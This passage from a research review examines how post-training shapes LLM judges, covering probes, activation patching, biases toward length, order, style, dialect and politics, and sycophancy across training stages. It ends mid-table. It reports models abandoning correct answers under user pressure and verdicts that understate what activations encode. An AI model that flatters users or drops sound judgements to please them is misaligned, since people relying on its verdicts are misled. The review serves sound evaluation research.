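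The lower layers mattered most for authorship. On the textbook summaries, a hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the Apertus base model and the rest from the SFT version had a d′ of 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the SFT version. The reverse hybrid had a d′ of −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first six SFT layers were enough to produce the full decline. Fine-tuning had therefore changed more than the last steps that put an answer into words.

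However, both Apertus hybrids fell outside the range of the two models they came from, so combining the layers itself affected the results. In Laubrock's check with statements on diverse facts, all hybrids stayed within or close to the range of their source models. But the models judged those statements well above chance, and combining layers may more easily disturb judgements that are close to chance.

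Activation patching tests which positions in the prompt account for the change in the model's judgments. The experimenter runs one version of the model, the donor, on the prompt and stores its activations after a chosen layer. The experimenter then runs the other version, the recipient, on the same prompt, but replaces its activations at selected positions after that layer with the donor's. The recipient's remaining layers run as usual and produce an answer. If the answer now matches the donor's, the activations at those positions account for the difference.

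By layer 16, in the middle of the network, the base and SFT versions of Apertus had interchangeable representations of the text but differed in the information carried from it to the question and answer cue that followed. Replacing the SFT version's activations for the text with the base model's left its d′ near zero, at −0.11. Replacing its activations for the question and answer cue instead raised d′ to 0.41, almost the base model's 0.43. Giving the base model the SFT version's activations for the question and answer cue lowered its d′ to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

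The results are less consistent in the lower layers. In Apertus, the text's own activations carried roughly a fifth to two thirds of the difference at several layers up to layer 12. In OLMo 2, they carried none of it for authorship but a great deal for negated statements. Giving the OLMo 2 base model the SFT version's layer 12 activations for the statement alone produced 82 percent of the repair. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement regardless of the task. Post-training can therefore change more than the readout. Patching shows where a difference is at a given layer, but the difference may have arisen elsewhere, because later positions have already gathered information from the text in the layers below.

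Laubrock trained a probe on one version of each model and tested it on the other. This lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at the positions of the text. At the last position, it lowered d′ by between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network, so training had rearranged the activations from which the model produces its answer.

A probe's accuracy may fall after further training only because the probe is out of date. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured this with a task in which the model had to recall which item the prompt paired with a name. During reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from .864 to .714, while the accuracy of new probes trained at each step fell only to .792. Someone who relied on the old probe would have overestimated how much information had become inaccessible.

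In Laubrock's study, some information seems to have become harder to recover. Even probes trained on the post-trained version did worse at the answer position in four of the six families, on at least one set of texts. On the textbook summaries, the probes' d′ fell by 0.90 for Gemma 3 4B and by 0.70 for OLMo 3 Think. A better way of reading the final activations might therefore not recover all the information in those models.

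### Changing the training data

To test whether training data can cause such changes, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model in five ways, using three random seeds for each. All five used the same 20,000 conversations from the official SFT data, and one used nothing else. Three added about 2,000 authorship judgements of German news articles, with correct labels, random labels, or labels that followed a stereotype by calling the more formal articles AI-written. The fifth added the same articles with a yes-or-no question about their topic instead of their authorship. The table gives the average d′ on authorship, with OLMo 2's official SFT checkpoint for comparison.

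| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Unrelated question | Official SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the training source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

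Training on correct labels made the model good at judging newspaper passages and moderately good at judging textbook summaries, even though the AI texts came from other systems. Training it to answer an unrelated question about articles was not enough to produce this result. Stereotyped labels helped somewhat on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts really were more formal than the human ones.

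Models trained on correct labels did worse than chance on the chats, and reliably worse than models trained on random labels. The features that distinguish AI news from human news indicate the opposite in a group chat. Laubrock checked this explanation message by message. A probe trained to recognise AI news in the base model's activations gave each chat a score. These scores had a rank correlation of .68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, and .04 with those of models trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only words or character sequences from the same news articles predicted the correct-label models' answers less well, with correlations of .32 and .43.

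Fine-tuning apparently made the model base its answers on a signal that the base model already represented, even where that signal was misleading. The model still represented the information needed to judge the chats, as probes trained on them had a d′ of 1.42 in the base model and 1.32 after training with correct labels. A few thousand labelled judgements can therefore greatly improve a judge on one kind of material while damaging it on another, and testing only on the first kind would not reveal the damage.

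The experiment does not show why the official models got worse. The run with nothing added left the answers close to the base model's, while official SFT lowered d′ to about −0.5 on both the newspaper passages and the textbook summaries. Laubrock's run used only 2 percent of the official conversations and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The cause could be the other 98 percent of the data or the heavier training, and further runs would be needed to tell which.

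### Unused information in other models

Other researchers have found similar gaps in models that grade text. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B score news summaries on four criteria. They then trained probes to predict expert ratings, and compared the models' scores and the probes' predictions with the experts' ratings. Perfect agreement is 1 and chance agreement is 0.

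| Criterion | Gemma 3 score | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 score | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | .50 | .68 | .59 | .68 |
| Consistency | .64 | .56 | .53 | .69 |
| Fluency | −.42 | .56 | −.11 | .60 |
| Relevance | .48 | .54 | .52 | .59 |

The probes did better in seven of eight cases, although the two differences for relevance were within the margin of error. The negative agreement on fluency could mean either that the judgements were inverted or that the scores were all much too low. The scores may have been too low because the rubric penalised formatting problems and every summary was in lower case. Haldar and colleagues refitted the reported scores to the expert ratings to correct for differences in scale. This improved agreement, but the probes on the activations still did better, so a wrong scale probably explains only part of the gap.

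Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers in which the worse answer looks better. The judges agreed with human labels 45.6 percent of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes trained on the judges' activations reached 84.6 percent. The probes could have gained most of that advantage by learning to prefer shorter answers, since always choosing the shorter one scores 79.9 percent. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels.

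The advantage was largest on benchmarks where length strongly predicted the human label. It was close to zero on the benchmark where length predicted the label least and disappeared on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Haldar and colleagues did find an advantage with that kind of scoring, so the format alone does not determine whether reading the activations helps. Both studies gave the probes human labels that the judges did not have. Neither compared judges with their base models, so the gaps they found may have existed before post-training.

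Probes on a model's own answers need similar caution, because a probe can seem to detect a model's private knowledge of its errors when it has mostly learned which questions are hard. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge as the ability to rank answers better from internal activations than from anything observable outside the model, and reports an average relative gap of 40 percent across three models. But in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted whether an answer was correct at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did.

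Even when a probe is more accurate than the model's stated answer, the missing information may already be in the model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe had an AUC of .964. The log-odds of "YES" against "NO", which need no probe, had an AUC of .887, but every value was above the threshold for answering "YES". Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, and placing four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. The base version of the model was also strongly biased towards "YES", so post-training had not created the problem.

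Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example of how comparing a probe with the model's verdict can mislead. Suppose a model always gives its first option a score of 0, and gives the second −1 when that option is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model always chooses the first option. A probe might identify all its errors, but so could anyone who looked at the second score. The fair comparison is therefore between the probe and the model's scores.

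Laubrock made that comparison, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain the result. Villuri and colleagues also found a case that no threshold could fix. When Qwen3 4B had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words, its AUC fell to .03 when the options were listed in one of the two orders. In nearly every pair of a valid and an invalid conclusion, it scored the invalid one higher. This suggests that it could tell them apart but matched them to the wrong letters.

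On the recall task, Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo 2 7B through its public checkpoints, and SFT again made the largest difference. Failures in 400 trials fell from 194 to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after the final stage. SFT also made the correct item easier to recover from the activations, with probe accuracy rising from .787 to .953 and then levelling off. For negated statements, the same model's probes were already at their maximum before training, so only its answers could improve.

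## What trained judges favour: length, order, style and social group

A judge can recognise a good answer and still be swayed by features that should not count, such as the answer's length or its place in the prompt. Preference training could create these biases, since it does not record why raters liked an answer, but they could also come from pretraining. To find out which, researchers have to measure how much a feature affects the verdict at more than one stage of training.

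### Measuring the weight of an irrelevant feature

A simple model of how a judge compares two answers, x and y, is

log-odds of choosing x = s + w_q · (quality of x − quality of y) + w_z · (feature of x − feature of y)

where s is the judge's preference for the position in which x appears, w_q the weight it gives to quality, and w_z the weight it gives to an irrelevant feature. For an impartial judge, s and w_z are both zero. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the log-odds for each point of quality and 0.5 each time the length doubles. If one answer is a point better but only a quarter as long, the two effects cancel and the judge has no preference.

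After averaging over both orders removes s, a regression can estimate w_z from natural differences between the answers in many pairs. However, if longer answers tend to be better and quality is measured imperfectly, the estimated weight on length will include some of the effect of quality. A paired edit avoids this by changing only that feature in one answer, though in practice a rewrite usually changes other things too.

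Because post-training usually makes a judge's probabilities more extreme, it raises the weight of every feature, including quality. The judge has become less impartial only if the weight of a feature other than quality (w_z) grows faster than the weight of quality (w_q).

### Story judges at each stage of training

Nik Khah and Bahreini studied the public checkpoints of two families of 7-billion-parameter models. OLMo-2 has a base model, an SFT version, a DPO version and a final version trained with checkable rewards. Zephyr starts from the Mistral 7B base model and has an SFT and a DPO version. Each of the seven checkpoints wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Eleven outputs were empty, which left 1,389 stories.

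The researchers first checked whether training had made the writing more predictable. They gave each story to a reader model and averaged the negative log-probability of its tokens, a measure they call surprise. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7 to 9 percent less surprising than the OLMo-2 base model's when the reader was the other family's base model. For Zephyr the drop was 24 to 25 percent, and nearly all of it came with SFT.

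Each checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories, 20 per prompt, in both display orders. The other family had written all the stories, and the two in a pair always came from different training stages. For each judge, Nik Khah and Bahreini fitted

p(x) = a + b · (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c · (log length of x − log length of y)

where p(x) is the probability of choosing story x. A negative b means that the judge favours predictable stories, and a positive c that it favours long ones. The table also shows how often each judge preferred an intact story to the same words in random order, out of 60 pairs.

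| Judge | Intact story "better" | Intact story "more creative" | Surprise slope b, "better" | Length slope c, "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% | −.057 | .005 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% | −.048 | .078 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% | −.064 | .102 |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% | −.069 | .108 |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% | .024 | .121 |
| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% | .023 | .131 |
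| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% | .076 | .202 |

When the question was which story was better, the judges' preference for predictable writing barely changed. The largest increase, in OLMo-2's final version, was about half a percentage point on an average pair. The preference decreased in Zephyr's DPO judge.

The study used only ten prompts, so it could have missed a larger effect. After seeing the results, Nik Khah and Bahreini resampled the prompts to calculate one-sided 95 percent upper bounds on how much training increased the preference for the more predictable story. For OLMo-2's final judge, the bounds were 2.7 points on an average pair and 4.9 points on a pair with an unusually large difference in surprise (the 90th percentile). For Zephyr's DPO judge, they were 2.1 and 4.3 points. The OLMo-2 base judge's entire preference was only about 2.6 points, so the data do not rule out that training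 doubled it. Bounds calculated from so few prompts may also be too low.

The direction of the preference is uncertain too. Later checkpoints write more predictable stories, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to distinguish from a preference for later checkpoints' work. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to separate the two by building pairs from Zephyr's final model alone. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.3 made the stories less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, but also made some of them incoherent. In a blind reading of eight pairs, four of them made this way, the two researchers thought the more predictable story was better in six. A mild preference for predictable stories may therefore be partly a preference for coherent ones.

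### Length, order and the word "creative"

Length and display order influenced the judges more after fine-tuning. Assuming the regression used natural logarithms, doubling a story's length raised its chance of being called more creative by less than half a percentage point with the OLMo-2 base judge and by about 7 points with the final one. For Zephyr, the increase grew from 8 to 14 points. The average difference between a judge's answers in the two display orders rose from .15 to .37 for OLMo-2 and from .15 to .21 for Zephyr.

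Some of this growth reflects stronger preferences in general. On the same question, the standard deviation of the judges' choice probabilities rose by a factor of 1.8 in OLMo-2 and 2.1 in Zephyr. OLMo-2's length and order effects grew faster than that, but Zephyr's length effect grew by a factor of only 1.7 and its order effect by 1.4. Training therefore seems to have given length and order more weight relative to other influences on the verdict in OLMo-2, but not in Zephyr.

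The preference for length also depended on the question. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges again favoured longer stories, and more so after training. OLMo-2's base judge favoured shorter ones, and training strengthened that preference, more than doubling the slope from −.069 to −.158. The researchers cut stories off at 220 tokens, so some of the longest ended mid-sentence. The cutoff may explain OLMo-2's result, because a judge that marks down unfinished stories would appear to favour shorter ones.

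When asked which story was "more creative", both base models passed the scrambled-story check, but every trained version failed it. Most of the trained judges mainly chose whichever story was labelled A. Zephyr's SFT judge instead chose the scrambled story 87 percent of the time. It put 99 percent of its probability on the two permitted letters, so checking the answer format would not have revealed a problem. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual".

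The trained models could still recognise a story, since all of them passed when asked which text was better. Putting the question in the model's chat template made no difference to the two SFT judges, but both passed when "creative" was changed to "better". The original prompt read "more better", but both SFT judges also passed with correct grammar. The check used scrambled stories, so it is less clear how badly the word "creative" misleads a judge when both texts are real ones. No judge, trained or untrained, was good at noticing that a story answered a different prompt.

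### Style, compared with human taste

Most other studies of judges' biases test only finished models, so they can show that a trained judge's preferences differ from people's, but not at which stage of training the difference arose.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used paired edits to study length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The two rewrites formed a pair, so side effects of rewriting should largely cancel. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three LLM evaluators (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

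The models disagreed with the human majority in 39 percent of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They nearly always chose answers with lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed in only about 15 percent of cases. The reward models also chose answers that agreed with the user no more often than people did. The LLM evaluators chose those answers about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

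The reward models' training data contained weaker versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may exaggerate small imbalances in their data. But their measure counts how often a model prefers the edited answer, not by how much. If two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model that gives jargon a tiny bonus will choose the answer with jargon every time. In ordinary use, where answers also differ in quality, that bonus might seldom change the model's choice.

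In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared style with quality more directly by asking judges for an overall preference and separate preferences on five criteria. Across the evaluated models, the style score had an average correlation of .999 with the overall score, compared with .88 for correctness and .11 for conciseness. This does not prove that style drove the overall preferences, because a judge that prefers an answer overall may also rate it highly on every criterion.

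The second test altered the answers of the highest-scoring model. A sarcastic tone reduced its score by 96 percent, while getting one important fact wrong in each answer reduced it by only 13 percent. Sarcasm is the larger change, since it affects every sentence and is impossible to miss. A judge may also have missed an error because it did not know the fact, which would be a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for style.

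*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reduces the role of ignorance by leaving out cases that the judge initially got wrong. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 kinds of irrelevant cue, including length, confident tone, invented authorities and claims about what most people think. The cues turned 35 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts wrong, and 10 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude's figure overstates the harm, because the cues turned 384 of its right verdicts wrong but also 291 wrong ones right, so its accuracy fell by only about two points.

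The same benchmark allows a rough comparison of training stages because it includes three reward models built from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the standard instruct model, and Tülu 3, another post-trained version whose training included reinforcement learning. "Specific detail" means needless figures and technical terms.

| Starting model | Accuracy without cues | Flipped, all cues | Flipped, length | Flipped, specific detail | Flipped, race |
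|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 79.3% | 26.6% | 31.8% | 38.2% | 43.1% |
| Instruct | 83.1% | 23.3% | 38.2% | 18.9% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 | 80.3% | 25.0% | 30.8% | 14.8% | 55.0% |

Earlier post-training made little difference overall, although it seems to have made the reward models much less likely to favour needless detail. All three starting models were then trained further as reward models, which may have hidden larger differences between them.

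### A judge's own writing

Judges also tend to favour answers that they wrote themselves. The story study does not show whether post-training strengthens this tendency, because no judge read stories written by models from its own family. The earlier studies that Nik Khah and Bahreini review do not show this either, because they tested only models that had already been post-trained.

Models may favour their own writing because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that, among models fine-tuned to recognise their own summaries, those that were better at recognising them also favoured them more. The evidence from individual summaries is less convincing. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's recognition of a summary as its own had a rank correlation of .41 with its preference for that summary, and the correlation did not change meaningfully as recognition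 improved.

Perceived quality could explain both why a judge prefers an answer and why it identifies the answer as its own. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) finds that models tend to claim authorship of text they consider good, which partly explains stronger models' apparent skill at recognising their own work. Recognition may therefore result from the preference rather than cause it.

Self-preference may also come from familiarity. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges that seemed to prefer their own writing were favouring text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. In both story-writing families, each later training stage up to DPO produced stories that were more familiar to the family's fully trained model, relative to its base model, on all ten prompts. Post-training could therefore make a judge favour its own family's writing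 more strongly even if its preference for familiar text stayed the same. Testing this would require each checkpoint to judge its own stories as well as another family's.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) approaches the matter from the other side, and explores whether changes to response style and post-training data can reduce self-preference.

### Social group

Stereotypes seem to come mostly from pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, from early pretraining through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they fit a stereotype, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent, and recorded which the model found more probable. In the smallest model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 percent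 of pretraining, when the model was also learning basic language skills. In all three sizes, the preference then stayed roughly level through post-training.

Individual stereotypes shifted a little after post-training. The preference for stereotypes about professions became 14 percent stronger in OLMo 2 1B and 10 percent stronger in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but 9 percent weaker in Llama 3.2 1B. Yahia and colleagues also disrupted the words naming the social group, then patched in activations from the other version of the model. The base model's activations restored the post-trained model's preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activations did, so the two versions apparently represent the stereotypes in much the same way.

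These tests measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, not its verdict on either one. A model may assign a high probability to a stereotype in ordinary text and still answer that it is false when asked.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, came closer to judgement by testing for covert bias, which appears when a text reveals the writer's group without naming it. They gave models social media posts in African American English and the same posts in Standard American English, and measured the probability of words describing the writer. The score for a trait t is

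q(t) = average of log[ p(t | African American English) / p(t | Standard American English) ]

so a positive score means that the model associates the trait more with African American English.

Before preference training, Llama 3 8B associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. DPO and two other preference training methods left this pattern largely unchanged. When posts in the two dialects differed in content, almost every model associated less prestigious jobs with African American English. Bias towards explicitly named groups was easier to change.

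SFT before preference training made the associations harder to change. With matched posts, DPO moved the trait scores by an average of .175 on its own, but only .053 after SFT. Meta's instruct version of Llama 3, which had much more post-training, showed a flatter pattern but associated nearly all the traits with Standard American English.

Stronger methods might still work, because Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and most of their preference data concerned general helpfulness and harmlessness rather than dialect. They also didn't ask the models to grade anything, so it is still unknown whether an essay's dialect affects its mark and whether post-training changes that.

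The race figures for the Llama reward models may reflect something other than racial bias. JudgeBiasBench adds a statement such as "I am black" to the better answer and leaves the worse one unchanged. A reward model might lower the score because the statement is out of place, for example in an answer about arithmetic. Adding an equally irrelevant statement, such as one about the writer's favourite colour, would help separate the two explanations.

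### Political partiality

Post-training data could tilt a judge politically even if little of it is about politics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classifies samples of OLMo 2's training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining data, 4.2 percent leaned left and 1.5 percent right, a ratio of about three to one. In the SFT data, the shares were smaller, at 1.5 and 0.12 percent, but the ratio was about twelve to one. In the DPO data, it was about six to one. The SFT sample contained 242 right-leaning documents, so a modest number of classification errors could change its ratio considerably.

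*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared OLMo's leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the positions taken in its post-training data and found no significant correlation. This is only weak evidence that slanted data does not slant a model's judgements, because the instruction data had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the preference data for only 10. With so few cases, a correlation would have to exceed about .5 or .6 to be significant.

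*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) tests models on an actual judgement task, classifying the sentiment a text expresses towards a politician. The largest Llama 3 and Qwen models rated right-wing and far-right politicians more negatively than the smaller models in those families did, and politicians of the centre and left more positively. This result compares model sizes rather than training stages. A more direct test would change only the party or politician named in a text and repeat the judgement at every training checkpoint, but no such test seems to have been published.

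### Training judges to ignore irrelevant features

Fine-tuning can also reduce these biases if the training data target them. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on new pairs of answers in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature such as jargon. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, and their scores on RewardBench barely changed. However, disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and for agreement with the user, which the models had not overvalued before.

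*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* trained judges on similar data covering every kind of cue in the paper. The table compares them with judges given ordinary training on judgements. JudgeBench is a separate test of how well judges pick the better answer.

| Judge | Training | Flipped by cues | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None as a judge | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
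| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Against bias | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model | Against bias | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% |

Nearly all of Qwen's improvement came from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Training it only to imitate a stronger model's reasoning barely lowered the flip rate, to 26.4 percent.

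The debiased judges were more accurate with the misleading cues than without them. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well in both conditions. These judges may have learned to treat features such as a confident tone as signs of a bad answer, because those features appeared on rejected answers in training. For most stylistic cues, the test also puts the feature on the worse answer, so this new bias would raise a judge's score. A fairer test would put the feature on the better answer half the time.

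*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge in three steps. SFT taught it to apply a grading rubric, DPO taught it to disregard features such as order, length and formatting, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for giving consistent verdicts whether it scored answers singly or compared them. The training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's agreement with human labels from 69.6 to 76.8 percent, or to 75.7 percent without the DPO step. Yang and colleagues conclude that their method reduces bias, but their main results measure agreement and consistency, and either could improve because the model became a better judge in general.

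A judge that does well on its own kind of test may do badly on others. In *On the Limitations of Fine-tuned Judge Models for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four specialised judges on LLMBar. On pairs designed to make the worse answer look better, these judges were right only 17 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 64 to 77 percent for GPT-4. The specialised judges scored 53 to 70 percent on ordinary pairs, which suggests that their lower scores on the designed pairs came from treating polish as a sign of quality.

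Those judges were built on older models and had no special training against bias. JudgeBiasBench also finds that specialised judges are often more biased than general assistants, but much of that gap may come from the models they were built on. Selene, a newer judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, changed 23.9 percent of its correct verdicts in response to the cues, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B changed 31.6 percent.

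Specialised training can also make a judge less responsive to instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked two of the judges to look for factual errors or toxic content, the judges were about as accurate as with their usual general prompts. A user could not correct such a judge's bias toward long or polished answers just by telling it to ignore length and polish.

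## Giving way to claims and objections

People who use a judge often tell it what they think. A student who asks whether a proof is valid may add that it looks right to them, and an editor may say that they believe the claim they want checked. A sycophantic judge slants its verdict to agree with the user, and may also reverse a sound verdict when the user objects.

The damage depends on how users' stated beliefs relate to the merits of their answers. If every user says their answer is right, and the judge becomes equally more favourable each time, only its threshold moves. If users are right only by chance, their beliefs act as noise. For example, suppose a judge has a d′ of 2 and calibrated log-odds, and each stated belief shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards the user's view. Its d′ falls to about 1.6, and changing the threshold cannot restore it.

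### Gap, push and flip

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by how often a model drops a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that this rate mixes two things: how far the suggestion moves the model, and how firmly the model held its answer. They measure the two separately:

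gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model has a log-odds gap of 1 in favor of its own answer on a question with two options, so it gives that answer a probability of 73 percent. A claim with a push of 1.5 toward the wrong answer reduces the gap to −0.5 and the probability to 38 percent, so the model changes its answer. After post-training, the gap is 3 (95 percent) and the push is 2, which leaves a gap of 1, so the model keeps its answer. The claim now has a larger effect, multiplying the odds of the wrong answer by 7.4 instead of 4.5, but someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that training had made the model harder to influence.

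As with length and order, though, the claim's weight should be measured relative to the evidence's. If training had tripled all the log-odds here, the push would have been 4.5 and the model would still have flipped, so the claim has lost relative weight. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, split flips in much the same way. They also divide each shift by the spread of the model's gaps, so that shifts are measured in relative terms.

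### Claims in the prompt

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model answered every question from four multiple-choice datasets, first by itself and then with a sentence in front that named one option. The sentences varied in who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they put it. To compare models fairly, the researchers sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths by the size of the gap.

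Post-training widened the typical gap between a model's first and second choices by a factor of about 2 to 20. Much of this widening is therefore the overconfidence described earlier, since accuracy changed by only a few points on three datasets and by up to 17 on the fourth. "I think the answer is X" pushed the trained models at least as strongly as their base models, but the trained models changed their answers less often because they started with larger gaps.

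Every base model already deferred to claims and gave some sources more weight than others. A professor's statement moved the models more than a bare mention of the option, and a user who insisted moved them more than one who was unsure. Across ten such comparisons, the direction was the same for a base model and its finished version in 196 of 200 cases. But the ten comparisons mostly involve large differences, and post-training did reorder sources of middling influence. It also widened the differences several-fold in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, though not in the Llama lineage.

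De Marez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 56 models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning mainly increased the models' preference for the true answer before any pressure was applied. It sometimes made small models more likely to change their answers under pressure, but usually made large models less likely to. On average, the models changed 55 percent of their answers when a claim was attributed to an expert and 47 percent when the user was very confident. They changed fewer than 1 percent when the prompt mentioned that the user was a professor but didn't endorse an answer.

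Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested models with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, wrong worked examples and a fake earlier reply by the model. The Llama 3.1 base model flipped its answer 11 times, and the instruct version did so about 5,950 times. The pattern was similar for Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, but the Qwen2.5 base model flipped more often than its instruct version.

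Yao and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because flip counts don't show how strongly the cue pushes a model. That can't be the whole explanation, because base models flipped more often than trained ones in Yao and colleagues' own data. More likely, the studies differ because Gupta and colleagues compare numbers of flips rather than rates. A base model that seldom chose the right letter without the cue had few correct answers that could flip.

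Their probes also suggest that base models register a user's suggestion. A probe on a base model's activations could predict which suggestions the instruct version would follow with an AUC of .70, compared with .54 when the prompt left out the suggestion. For the other cues they compared, including the cue made little difference.

### Objections after an answer

Yao and colleagues also let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or naming an alternative. They could measure only three base models because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter.

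On MMLU, those three base models mostly kept their answers. With correct answers split into fifths by firmness, they dropped almost none in the firmest fifth and at most 20 percent in any other, except for Qwen2.5's two least firm fifths. The finished assistants dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest. At every level of firmness, each trained checkpoint gave way more often than its base model. However, base models did give way on one dataset whose questions had only two options.

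Naming an alternative answer had a much stronger effect. When "I think the answer is X" appeared before the question, post-trained models followed it on 12 to 52 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they changed 61 to 100 percent of their correct answers. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage of post-training, and the Mistral and Llama assistants changed nearly all of theirs. The Mistral base model kept its firmest answers, but the Llama base model changed about half of its answers, regardless of how firm they were.

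The two results apply to different uses of a judge. When a judge reads an essay along with its author's opinion of it, that opinion is a claim in the prompt, and much of the judge's deference to it probably comes from pretraining. Post-training seems to do most of the harm when the judge faces an objection, such as a dissatisfied student disputing a mark. Both results come from single-letter answers without written reasoning.

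### Which stage of post-training is responsible

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, because people like being agreed with. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the public checkpoints of three models using three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question under pressure. The Perez benchmark measures how often it agrees with an opinion in the user's self-description, with 50 percent as the neutral point. ELEPHANT measures whether advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing. The table gives sycophancy in percent.

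| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
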